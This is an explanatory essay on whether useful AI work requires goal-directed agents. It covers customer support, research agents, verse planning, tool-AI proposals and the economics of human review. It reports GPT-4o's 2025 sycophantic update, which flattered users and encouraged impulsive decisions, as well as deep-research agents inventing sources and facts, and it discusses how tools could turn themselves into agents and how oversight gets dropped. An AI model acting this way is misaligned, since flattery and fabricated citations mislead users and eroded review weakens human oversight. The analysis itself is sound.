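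A Klarna spokesperson told CX Dive that the assistant still handled two-thirds of enquiries, and that repeat issues had fallen by 25 per cent since its launch. The fall in repeat issues is the closest Klarna has come to publishing a measure of whether problems stayed solved, and it counts against the idea that the assistant was simply closing cases that later reopened. But Klarna has an interest in publishing favourable figures, and the fall could have other causes, such as fewer faults in its products. In his remark about quality, Siemiatkowski didn't say what had got worse.

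Klarna has continued to automate since then. By early 2026 it said its assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time staff, according to Sacra's investor-research page *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. The page describes human support as becoming a premium service while AI handles the easy questions. In May 2026, City AM's *Klarna swings back to profit after delivering second $1bn quarter* reported that the company's total headcount had halved since the start of 2022. In November 2026, Klarna announced in *From returns to restaurant bookings* that it had opened a waiting list for a personal assistant that finds products, buys them and handles returns. Klarna therefore changed its view of which conversations people should handle, but it kept the agent throughout.

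### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI has published a more detailed account of what can happen when a company trains a system on its users' reactions. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users excessively, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

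OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains such updates. The model first learns to imitate ideal replies written by people or other models. It is then trained by reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of scores for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down often means something went wrong, but users also tend to favour replies that agree with them.

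OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main score that limited flattery. This resembles the half-point penalty for reopened cases, which is in the score but too small to change the result. OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the thumbs-up data. The hidden instructions may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have found relevant differences between the versions before and after the withdrawal.

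The tests before release had a similar gap. The model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because of the positive user data. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's published guidelines for its models explicitly discourage flattery, but the model flattered users anyway. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune that the model "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". This is fair under the behavioural definition, since treating the model as wanting to please predicts much of what it wrote. But it doesn't show that the model planned to win approval. The process OpenAI describes, rating replies to prompts, can make flattery more likely even if the model never predicts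 how a user will react.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Training would then depend less on immediate scores and more on the results of longer interactions. This could correct the mistake in the router example, where the benefit of the better reply comes later. But it would also make the system better at producing whatever OpenAI uses to measure long-term satisfaction. If the measure were how often people come back, for instance, the system could score well by making them dependent on it.

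## Researching and writing articles

A false figure in an article can go unnoticed for years, whereas customers usually complain soon after a support agent fails them. The writer also has to decide what the article should contain, and can't get that in advance from a customer or a database.

Suppose a magazine wants an article on whether a town's new 20 mph speed limit has made its streets safer. A language model can write a fluent one by prediction alone. Its training data includes plenty of text about speed limits, so it can explain why slower cars injure fewer people, go through the usual objections and arrange everything in a sensible order. But if that data doesn't include the number of injuries in the town last year, the model will produce a number that looks right.

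A reporter would look the figure up. The council's press release says injuries fell by half. The reporter opens the police data behind that claim and notices that the council now leaves out minor injuries, which could explain part of the fall. The reporter then needs to find out when the definition changed and what happened in nearby towns that kept their old limits. The reporter couldn't have listed these searches at the start, because they came from reading the police data. The reporter also has to decide when another search isn't worth the time.

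### What a fact is worth

Decision theorists have a measure for this last decision. The value of information is how much better you can expect a decision to become if you find out a given fact first. In symbols,

VOI(X) = Σₓ P(x) × maxₐ E[V | a, x] − maxₐ E[V | a]

Here X is the unknown fact, x is one of its possible values, a is an action and V is the value of the result. The first term is the value you can expect if you learn the fact and then pick the best action. The second is the value you can expect if you pick an action now.

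Suppose printing the council's claim gains the magazine 10 points if the claim is true and loses it 40 if the claim is false, because of the correction and the loss of trust. Leaving it out is worth 0. If the claim has a 70 per cent chance of being true, printing it unchecked is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5, so the reporter should leave it out. With a check that settled the question, the reporter could print the claim only if it was true, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The value of the information is therefore 7, and the check is worth doing if the resources it uses are worth less than 7 points.

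If the reporter is already 99 per cent sure of the claim, printing it unchecked is worth 9.5 and checking it first is worth 9.9, so the same check is worth only 0.4. Learning the name of the council's press officer is worth nothing, because the reporter would do the same thing whatever the name was.

Reporters don't do this arithmetic, and a habit such as "check every number in a press release" gives them much of the benefit. But the formula shows that choosing a search well depends on predicting what it might find and what difference each finding would make. Choosing this way meets the mechanistic definition of goal-directedness.

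### Finding one change in 1,000 copies

Choosing well what to read next can save a reporter a great deal of work. Suppose a web archive holds 1,000 daily copies of the council page that defines an injury, with the old wording in the early copies and the new wording in the later ones. The reporter can open the middle copy and tell from its wording which half contains the change. Each check halves the number of copies left to search, so ten checks are enough to find the exact day, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

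Someone opening copies at random would have to find both the last old copy and the first new one. That takes about 670 looks on average, and after 700 looks the chance of having found both is just under half.

| Narrow the change down to | Always opening the middle copy | Opening copies at random, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 4 looks | about 18 |
| 10 days | 7 looks | about 200 |
| The exact day | 10 looks | about 670 |

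In machine learning, active learning means that the system chooses which examples get labelled. For simple problems like this one, the number of labels it needs grows with log(1/ε), where ε is the error we accept. If the examples are drawn at random, the number grows with 1/ε.

### Branwen's argument about prediction

The essayist Gwern Branwen cites this result in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argues that agents have an economic advantage, and claims that AI able to choose its actions will also be better at prediction, which is what tools are supposed to be good at.

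He finds useful choices at every level of a system. While computing an answer, a network can choose which parts of the input to concentrate on and how long to keep computing. During training, a system can choose which examples to train on next and how much to adjust itself after each one. Software can choose the design of the network, such as its number of layers. A system can also run experiments in the world and learn from the results.

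According to Branwen, these choices help because a system learns very little from most data. A network that has seen 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat learns more from another cat photo than from another dog photo. Data collected from experts also has gaps, because experts avoid the worst mistakes and the data therefore doesn't show what happens after them. His best-known example is AlphaGo, which first learned to predict the moves in human games of Go. It then played against itself, reaching positions that had never come up in the human games, and improved from professional strength to stronger than any human player.

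Branwen also gives a short proof. An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. The proof doesn't show how much better the agent is, and Branwen admits that someone could accept it and still think agents and tools are equally intelligent. It also assumes that the agent has had enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. He concedes that the methods he describes are harder to build and can need much more computation to train.

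The archive example shows one limit of the argument. "Open the middle copy" is a fixed rule that a programmer could write in a few lines. It responds to each answer, but it doesn't predict anything or compare options, and no other method can guarantee an answer in fewer looks. Even opening every tenth copy, which ignores the answers, narrows the change to ten days in about 100 looks, half as many as opening copies at random. These rules work because the problem is simple. If the council had changed its definition, changed it back and changed it again, the halving rule would find one of the changes and miss the other two.

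Large passive datasets have also worked better than the argument might suggest. Language models acquired most of their knowledge from text that developers collected in bulk, with no selection by the models. Choosing examples carefully saves a lot of money when each label is expensive, but much less when the next billion words are nearly free. Branwen himself remarks on how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after learning only to predict text. This only partly answers his argument, though, because developers now add a great deal of reinforcement learning after the text prediction.

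Most of the choices on Branwen's list are also very different from pursuing an outcome in the world. A network that focuses on one corner of a photo, or a training program that picks the next example, has no plan for anything beyond that task. His argument bears on premise 2 mainly where the data has to come from outside the system and each piece takes effort to get, as in research for an article.

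### Inside a research agent

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces a research agent to three actions: searching the web, opening a page, and stopping. The agent program runs in a loop, and the model picks one action at each step. A search returns a ranked list of titles, URLs and short extracts, and opening a page returns its text. After choosing to stop, the model writes the answer or report from what it has collected.

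Each of these choices can go wrong. Yu and colleagues describe agents that repeat a vague search almost unchanged, rely on the extracts without opening the pages, follow a side issue for many steps, or stop before they have enough evidence. An agent that read only the extracts would probably have repeated the council's claim. When agents write long reports, they also overlook contradictions between sources, fill gaps with invented material, and drift away from the original request as the record grows.

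In 2021, OpenAI's WebGPT gave a version of GPT-3 a text-only browser so that it could search, follow links and collect quotations before answering a question. Stanford's STORM (2024) simulated conversations in which a writer questioned an expert whose answers came from web searches. It repeated this from several points of view, then drew up an outline and wrote an article in the style of Wikipedia. STORM's designers fixed the order of these stages, while the model came up with the questions.

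Most large AI companies now sell a "deep research" product that searches for some minutes and returns a long report with citations. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such reports cover. The researchers built trees of linked topics from Wikipedia and used them to write 144 broad research questions. They gave the questions to 16 agents and had a language model check the reports for 44,102 specific connections between topics. Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall coverage, at 57 per cent, followed by Grok 4.5 at 51 per cent. A good report can score below 100 per cent, because good writers leave things out on purpose and the agents never saw the list of connections.

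Qwen3.8 Max covered 37 per cent of the checklist with its maker's own web search, and 48 per cent in an agent program that Huang and colleagues wrote, which had a fixed workflow and budget. Part of the gain may be because their program searched a copy of Wikipedia, where the checklist came from. The result still suggests that a research agent's performance depends on the program around the model as well as on the model.

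### Citations that don't support the claim

Coverage is only useful if the facts are right. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models research 130 questions and write reports with links to their sources. Software matched each sentence with its citation and tested whether the link worked. A language model then judged whether the cited page was on the right topic and whether it supported the specific facts in the sentence.

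| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks on a few links will therefore find working pages about the right subject, and may wrongly conclude that the claims are sound. (All of these models have since had successors.)

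Onweller and colleagues also varied how much two of the models could search. When the limit rose from 2 to 150 tool uses, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, while the links stayed as reliable and the pages as relevant. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts from different sources when they have to combine too many.

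At first sight this contradicts the idea that information has value. A perfect reasoner can't expect to lose by learning a free fact, since it can always ignore it. But suppose that an agent checking the council's claim misreads the evidence with probability m and always trusts its reading. The check is then worth

0.7 × (1 − m) × 10 − 0.3 × m × 40 = 7 − 19m

If the agent misreads one time in ten, the check is still worth 5.1. If it misreads more than about 37 per cent of the time, checking is worse for the magazine than leaving the claim out. So a research agent has to judge what it finds as well as choose what to look for.

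The fall in accuracy may be less serious than it looks. A report based on two searches probably makes fewer and simpler claims than one based on 150, so the longer report could contain more supported claims in total even though a smaller share of its claims hold up. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, though the citation may not have been intended for all of them. The judging model could also make mistakes. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight models as judges of factual support, on examples chosen to be hard. The models scored between 0.65 and 0.75 on a scale where 1 means no mistakes.

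Other tests also find many unsupported claims. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) found that 59 to 77 per cent of the statements in reports from eight commercial products were factually supported, depending on the product. These tests don't measure whether the sources are reliable, so the council's press release would count as good support for the council's claim. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no current benchmark checks the whole chain from a claim to its citation, the passage cited and the reliability of the source.

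### Where the errors come from

If bad citations came mainly from bad searches, they would be evidence that agents plan their research poorly. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through three open-source multi-agent systems, in which a searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. They compared each agent's sentences with the material that agent had received, so they could tell which one had introduced a mistake.

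Agents that condensed one page at a time made the fewest mistakes. In Nvidia's system, AI-Q, 4 per cent of the extracts from single pages were faulty, compared with 62 per cent of the sentences that summarised all the results of a search and 71 per cent of those in the researcher's notes. Many of these mistakes never reached the reader. The orchestrator introduced 85 per cent of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. Most of its errors were citation mistakes, such as a correct statement that had lost its source, and about 31 per cent were inventions.

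Hirsch and colleagues made two simple changes. They told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation, and gave it raw extracts from the web pages instead of the researcher's notes. As a result, the share of claims supported by their citations rose by 5 percentage points, with no loss of quality elsewhere. Like the rule that made Anthropic's shop agent check prices before quoting them, these changes needed no extra planning by the AI.

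A fixed check can almost eliminate the crudest citation errors. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) found that between 3 and 13 per cent of the web addresses cited by ten older systems had probably never existed. Google's deep research agent was the worst of the ten, while OpenAI's invented only 3.5 per cent. Rao and colleagues then gave three models a small program that tests whether a link works. GPT-5.1's share of dead links fell from 16 per cent to 0.6 per cent, and the other two models also ended below 1 per cent. In an early trial, a much smaller model called the program but kept proposing addresses the program had just flagged.

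Like a programmer's tests, the link checker works because it gives the agent a clear result to correct against. No such program exists for the harder parts of the speed-limit article, such as deciding whether the nearby towns make a fair comparison. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), based on about 1,000 reports, concludes that agents' main weaknesses are also in the harder parts of the work. The agents mostly understood their tasks but struggled to combine evidence, verify it and make plans that held up after setbacks.

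For an article with new facts, the middle reading of premise 2 looks right, because each search depends on the last finding, and a list of searches written in advance would have missed the change of definition. The planning can be quite shallow, though. An agent that picks one sensible search at a time and follows a few good habits would do much of the work on the speed-limit article. The reporter could also choose every search and have a model condense each page, the part models do most reliably, but the magazine would still be paying for most of the reporter's day.

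A model can write an article that needs no new facts, such as a general explanation of how speed affects injuries, without looking anything up. Writing such an article therefore counts as goal-directed only on the weakest reading of the term, if at all.

### Planning a line of verse

Writing without research may still involve another kind of planning. A person who writes a rhyming couplet often picks the last word first and then builds the line towards it. A language model writes one token at a time, so one might expect it to improvise until the end of the line and then look for a rhyme.

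Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to see which it does. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated functions, so the researchers trained a stand-in for parts of the network. It was made of 30 million "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable idea such as a word or a sound. The researchers could then trace which features contributed to each word of the output.

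Researchers gave a language model the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and another possible rhyme, "habit", were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the model's use of "like" in the middle of that line, which set up a comparison with a rabbit.

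A trace through a stand-in could mislead, so the researchers tested it by changing activity inside the real model. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed the middle of the line to lead up to "habit". When they added "green" features from a different poem, the line ended in "green". In a random sample of 25 poems, adding the features for a chosen word made the model end its line with that word 70 per cent of the time. In the couplet, the change worked only when made at the line break, which suggests that the model had selected the ending there.

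This is better evidence of planning than anything a model writes about its own reasoning, because the researchers changed the plan and the line changed with it. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may have improvised, or the method may have missed the plan. The method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of all the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. The experiment shows that the model had more than one ending available, but not that it predicted how good each line would be and compared the scores, as the mechanistic definition requires.

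The result does mean that a system that only predicts text can also plan it, so "prediction alone" is a less restrictive description than it sounds. Training a network to predict the next word rewards anything that improves the prediction, and in a rhyming poem it helps to settle the end of the line early. But planning within a sentence is different from pursuing an outcome in the world. The plan for "rabbit" concerned the model's next few words. It didn't involve obtaining anything, checking whether a reader liked the poem, or trying again if the reader didn't. A research agent does have to do some of these things, but nobody has yet shown that it uses the same mechanisms for them.

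### A forecast about novels

Unlike a research project, a novel needs no new facts, but it takes more planning than a couplet because the author may have to prepare in chapter two for something that happens in chapter thirty. Nate Soares used the example of a novel in a 2023 post, *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, where he claimed that AI's weakness at long tasks and its lack of desires were more or less the same fact.

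In the comments, one reader gave a 70 per cent chance that by 1 December 2025 AI would write novels that won at least half of their comparisons with a random novel from a typical American bookshop. The judges would be people who didn't know which book was which, or language models that agreed with people at least 70 per cent of the time. He was 85 per cent confident that, if this happened, AI about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. Together, these figures give about a 60 per cent chance that AI would write competitive novels without general goal-directedness. He expected most of the apparent agency to come from an agent program that would prompt the model to plan, criticise, write and revise in turn.

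The deadline has passed, and nobody seems to have publicly held the contest he described, so we have only indirect evidence about whether the forecast was right. Yu and colleagues found that agents drift from their instructions as the record grows, which is a reason to doubt that models can easily keep a plot coherent for 300 pages. But an agent program can store the plot outside the model, as STORM stored its outline. To foreshadow a betrayal, the model then needs only a note that the betrayal is coming and an instruction to hint at it. That takes planning, but the program can keep the plan in a file and delete it when the book is finished.

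The rhyming experiment also slightly favours the forecaster's view that this kind of skill doesn't need general goals, since Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote towards an ending using features that were active only at the line break. But one line of verse is very little evidence about a whole book, and developers have since trained newer models on long tasks.

Even a clear win for the AI novels would have settled only part of the dispute. Readers might choose a book for its sentences even if its plot is incoherent. As another commenter objected, the forecast also never defined "tool-like", the property the two sides disagreed about. The forecaster suggested asking a random group of AI researchers to rate how much the system seemed to want things.

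## Whether tools without goals could do the same work

A novelist could use an AI that can't write a whole book. They could ask it for an outline, pick the best parts and ask for criticism of each chapter, while keeping the overall plan in their own head. If premise 3 is right, arrangements like this are slower, more expensive or more prone to mistakes than an AI that can pursue the goal itself.

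### Karnofsky's tool AI

Holden Karnofsky proposed the best-known alternative to agents while he was co-executive director of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explains why GiveWell did not recommend the institute, which worked on the dangers of advanced AI. One of his objections was that the institute seemed to ignore the difference between a tool and an agent.

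Karnofsky's example is the route finder in Google Maps, which scores each possible route on things like distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. According to Karnofsky, a tool and an agent would both calculate which action scores highest on the available data. The agent would then carry out that action, whereas the tool would show it to the user, along with its likely intermediate results and some other high-scoring options.

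Karnofsky's tool therefore plans, at least in the sense of predicting and scoring the results of actions. He could accept premise 2 and still deny that the AI has to act. Programmers can leave out the execution if they can separate it from the scoring. He thought nearly all software at the time could run this way. For example, Watson, IBM's program for playing the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could have displayed its best candidate answers without speaking any of them.

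Developers don't write the scoring in a language model as a separate step, but they can still easily turn an agent into a tool by having the program show a person each action the model chooses before running it. It is just as easy to turn a system that proposes each action and waits for approval into an agent by removing the wait.

One objection is that scoring options well may take more data, and collecting data is itself an action. Karnofsky replies that the tool can use the data it has, plus a short list of safe ways to get more, such as a search engine. For anything else, it can explain what data it needs and why. People could stop reviewing a particular kind of request once they had seen the tool handle it well, though each check they drop makes the tool a little more like an agent. For example, a house-finding tool might start by asking before it opened any public record, then later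 open records freely but still ask before contacting a seller.

### Results and advice

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Branwen replies that people want results, and that advice is only a substitute for them. A driver would rather get to the destination without driving. An investor doesn't want excellent advice about a share that will be a bargain for a few microseconds, because no person could act on it in time. He accepts that laws, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents in some areas, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

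He also points out that a route finder is less passive than it looks, because millions of drivers follow its directions and so change the traffic. If it sends each driver on the route that's fastest for that driver alone, everyone's journey can take longer. Similarly, landlords who accept the same rent recommendations can move a whole market.

His other main reply is the superset argument, that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool because an agent can always decline to act. But a company can only buy systems that developers have managed to build, and these may be far from the best possible.

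Suppose a tool that drafts payments for a clerk to approve is worth $100,000 a year to a company, and a perfect agent would be worth $130,000. If the real agent costs $20,000 a year more to train and test, and loses $15,000 a year by sometimes paying bills it should have queried, it is worth $95,000. The company should keep the tool, even though the proof is still valid. Branwen himself adds the condition that the agent must operate long enough to make up for what it loses by exploring.

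The argument also leaves out the value of a guarantee. An agent that can decline to pay a bill may still pay it by mistake or because somebody has tricked it, while a tool with no access to the bank account can't pay it at all. In the comments on *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, one reader argues that any alternative to goal-directed agents has to be both safe and efficient, and that competition may turn it into something close to an agent anyway. Shah replies that a chance of causing a catastrophe itself makes a system less efficient, which makes it easier for safer designs to compete. He concedes that people might build the riskier system because they underestimate the danger or are in a race.

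### What human review costs

A person who has to approve each recommendation takes time, and this limits how much the AI can speed up the whole process. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the size of the limit. If review takes a share r of the original time and can't be shortened, and the AI does everything else s times faster, the whole process becomes

1 / (r + (1 − r)/s)

times faster. However fast the AI is, the result can't exceed 1/r.

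| Review as a share of the original time | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

Branwen uses the example of high-frequency trading, in which software buys and sells within fractions of a second. If a person overseeing the software accounts for half the delay in each decision, faster software can never make the firm trade more than twice as fast. A rival without an overseer would reach the best prices first.

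Speed matters less in most work. Suppose an insurer takes ten hours to settle a claim, including one hour for a senior employee to check the decision. If an AI did the other nine hours of work instantly, each claim would take one hour. The check would limit how fast the insurer could settle each claim, but the insurer could still settle as many claims as it liked by hiring more checkers. If an hour of work costs $50, the labour cost per claim would fall from $500 to $50. Removing the check would save at most another $50, so keeping the check would still give the insurer nine-tenths of the possible saving.

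That last $50 matters if competitors can do without it. An insurer that pays $51 per claim, including a dollar for the AI, will struggle against one that pays only the dollar, unless the check prevents expensive mistakes. Review is worth its price when

p × q × L > c + (1 − p) × f × M

Here p is the chance that the AI's proposed action is wrong, q is the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches, and L is the loss from a wrong action. The cost of the review, including any delay, is c, f is the chance that the reviewer rejects a good action, and M is the loss from rejecting it.

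Suppose one payment in 100 is wrong, the clerk who approves payments catches 80 per cent of these, and each wrong payment costs $1,000. Review then prevents an average loss of $8 per payment. If a check costs $3 and the clerk wrongly blocks one good payment in 200, at a cost of $100 each time, the right-hand side is about $3.50 and the company should keep the clerk. If the AI improves until only one payment in 1,000 is wrong, review prevents an average loss of 80 cents per payment and costs more than four times as much. For payments where a mistake would cost $100,000, review still prevents an average loss of $80. The company could therefore review only the large payments, which would greatly reduce r.

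Reviewers may also contribute less as AI improves. Branwen gives the example of "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. In the late 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who often weren't grandmasters won by choosing among the moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, decided more and more games, and people now mainly help by preparing the openings. In the formula, p had become so small that the errors people introduced outweighed the ones they caught.

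Chess players soon find out whether they should have trusted the program, but an insurer may not. The people who check the tool's decisions for it could lose skill if they spend years approving ones that are nearly always right. They also depend on information from the tool. Branwen cites a point by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, that a tool's summary might omit a drawback that matters greatly to people, or present its suggestion as attractively as possible.

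Review is therefore most valuable for rare, expensive and irreversible actions, especially when the reviewer knows something the AI doesn't. Buying a house is a good example. Review is less valuable for routine steps such as opening a web page during research, because a reporter who had to approve every page would lose most of the benefit of using the agent.

### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, a researcher best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposes dividing the work among many AI services. In his Comprehensive AI Services model, these services together can do everything a general AI could, but none has a broad goal. Branwen summarises Drexler as arguing that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency.

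*AI safety without goal-directed behavior* describes a simple example with two services. A planner spends an hour producing a plan for some goal. An executor then spends an hour on the next step and leaves instructions for whatever comes after. Each service is bounded, because it does one kind of job, and episodic, because it stops at the end of the hour. It therefore has no reason to accept a worse result now for a better one next month. Shah notes that a service could still be goal-directed within its hour.

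Four services could share the instalments project. One would map the code that uses the payment value, another would plan the change, a third would edit the files and a fourth would run the tests. When the tax report failed its test, the fourth service would record the failure and the second would use that record to make a new plan.

Together, though, these services keep working toward a finished feature and change course when they meet an obstacle. If no person intervenes between the request and the result, they form a goal-pursuing system, even though no part of it has the goal for more than an hour. Drexler's model, if it works, counts against the idea that useful AI must be a single system with long-term aims. The five premises don't include that idea, so his model is a better reply to the later steps of the danger argument than to premise 3.

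Dividing work between services can also help or hurt quality. It gave the Bun translation independent reviewers, but in the research system AI-Q, most of the final errors arose when one agent assembled the others' work.

Drexler doesn't deny that people will also build agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as writing that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated". The post accepts that tools will probably be key components of safe general AI, but warns that the same methods would make it easy to build unsafe agents. Even an AI that developers deliberately kept ignorant of the world could perhaps become a general agent if someone retrained it on real data.

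### Barak's predictors

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argues that a large predictor with no goals can supply most of an AI system's intelligence, because training on a fixed body of data is the most efficient known way to turn computing power into intelligence. He sees tools and agents as specialists rather than competitors. He accepts that people will build useful agents, and he doesn't claim that tools alone would bring the same economic benefits.

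He gives the example of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. He estimates that 99.9 per cent of the computation went into training it to predict text, and that turning it into a useful chatbot took only light adaptation. He compares the predictor to a forklift, which lifts heavy loads wherever somebody drives it.

This is a reasonable answer to Branwen's claim that agents will be better at prediction too, but a much weaker one to premise 3. If training a model costs $100 million in total, and 0.1 per cent of that goes on turning a predictor into a system that carries out tasks, that step costs $100,000. The larger the predictor's share of the intelligence, the cheaper it is to turn the predictor into an agent. A predictor can't carry out tasks by itself, so customers who want tasks carried out will pay for that step.

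Barak's figure also describes an early chatbot. Developers have since added far more reinforcement learning, so the proportion in a current model may be quite different.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a predictor designed from the start to have no goals. This "Scientist AI" has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts track uncertainty, so an answer comes with a probability. If asked whether the new speed limit made the town's streets safer, the system would weigh several explanations for the fall in injuries, including the change of definition, and report how likely each one was.

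A predictor can influence events even if nobody gave it a goal. A forecast that a candidate will lose may discourage the candidate's supporters and so make the loss more likely, and training that rewards accurate forecasts could favour such self-fulfilling ones. Bengio and colleagues would therefore have the system answer as if it did not exist or had no effect on the world. They would also use a training objective that does not depend on real-world interactions and has a single best solution, so that more computing power brings the system closer to that solution.

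They suggest three uses for the system. It could help human scientists, for instance by predicting the results of experiments. It could help researchers safely build even more intelligent systems. It could also act as a guardrail for AI agents, blocking any proposed action that it estimated was too likely to cause harm.

The guardrail partly addresses the cost of human review. An automatic check might take a fraction of a second, so r would be tiny and c close to zero. But an agent still proposes the actions, and an agent and a guardrail running without a person form a goal-pursuing system, though perhaps a much safer one.

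For research, a person or an agent still has to run the experiments and decide what to study next. Bengio and colleagues write that agency "would be required to perform many of the tasks that humans execute", which is close to premise 2. They argue that society could get many of the benefits of AI without agents, and that the danger of agents justifies giving up the rest.

Their paper is a research plan, and in June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea. Even if the design succeeds, other people could build an agent around it. A short program could list some possible actions, use the system to estimate how likely each was to achieve a goal, and carry out the best one. Shah makes the same point about software that only proves or disproves statements. If somebody uses it to find which action would maximise some function and then takes that action, the resulting behaviour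 is goal-directed. The program would still need good candidate actions, which are hard to find for a large job, but a language model can supply them.

### How tools become agents

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, makes a much stronger claim than premise 3. He argues that once developers can make human-level agents, these agents will be able to beat people who use tools in every important competition, including those for money, power and knowledge. This is one of the conclusions of a series of posts that he did not finish, so his case for it is partly an outline.

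One argument for using agents rather than tools is that a human-level agent can use the same tools as a person, so an employer who replaces the person with the agent loses little in ability. The agent can also work faster and around the clock, without waiting for approval. In advanced chess, where people play with the help of programs, the programs could replace the people once they were strong enough.

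The word "every" is hard to defend, however. Some customers want a human therapist, and some decisions legally need a person's signature. A person may also catch mistakes that an agent would miss, because the agent shares blind spots with tools built on the same model. The claim is more plausible for work where buyers care only about the result and can check it easily. It also doesn't apply to present systems, which are not yet human-level. Demirer and colleagues found that AI and human effort are poor substitutes for each other in software development, so for now a person with good tools often outcompetes an agent.

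In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong suggests another way tools could turn into agents. He imagines a tool that has to find the best plan for some goal, using whatever resources its owner has. Those resources include the tool itself, which is clever and perhaps able to improve itself. For almost any goal, the best plan may therefore be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This might not be explicit in the plan, which could be a complicated scheme that has this effect, or one that leads people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

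The argument doesn't require the tool to have a desire, although the title suggests one. Suppose a client asks for the best way to find an underpriced house over the next six months. In one plan, the client spends an hour every evening asking the tool about new listings. In another, the software checks the listings itself every ten minutes and makes offers within agreed limits. A tool that ranks plans by the client's time and the expected saving will correctly put the second plan first.

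Several commenters were unconvinced. One argued that a tool told to do a limited task and then stop would not create an agent, because the agent would keep going. Armstrong answered that telling a tool to suggest a plan and stop limits the tool, but not what the plan contains. Another commenter pointed out that Google Maps doesn't give you the route to Timbuktu when you ask for the way to Tunbridge Wells. That is a fair reply for a route finder, whose only options are roads, but Armstrong's argument applies only to a tool that can consider new uses for software, including itself. Armstrong agreed that he had described a toy case and that the real question was how far it generalises.

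Another commenter asked how anyone would stop people from making a tool more like an agent when each small step seemed sensible at the time. The tool wouldn't have to plan this. A company might let the software open web pages without asking, then send routine emails, then make payments under $100, and each change could be justified under the test for when review is worth the effort.

### RAND's two worlds

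In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Tobias Sytsma (2025) of the American research organisation RAND tries to estimate how much an economy would lose if it used AI only as a tool. Sytsma compares two extreme cases between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, AI agents do jobs by themselves, at least as well as people, and can make more agents.

In Tool World the economy's output is

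Y = K^α × (A × H)^(1 − α)

and in Agent World it is

Y = K^α × (A × (H + ωN))^(1 − α)

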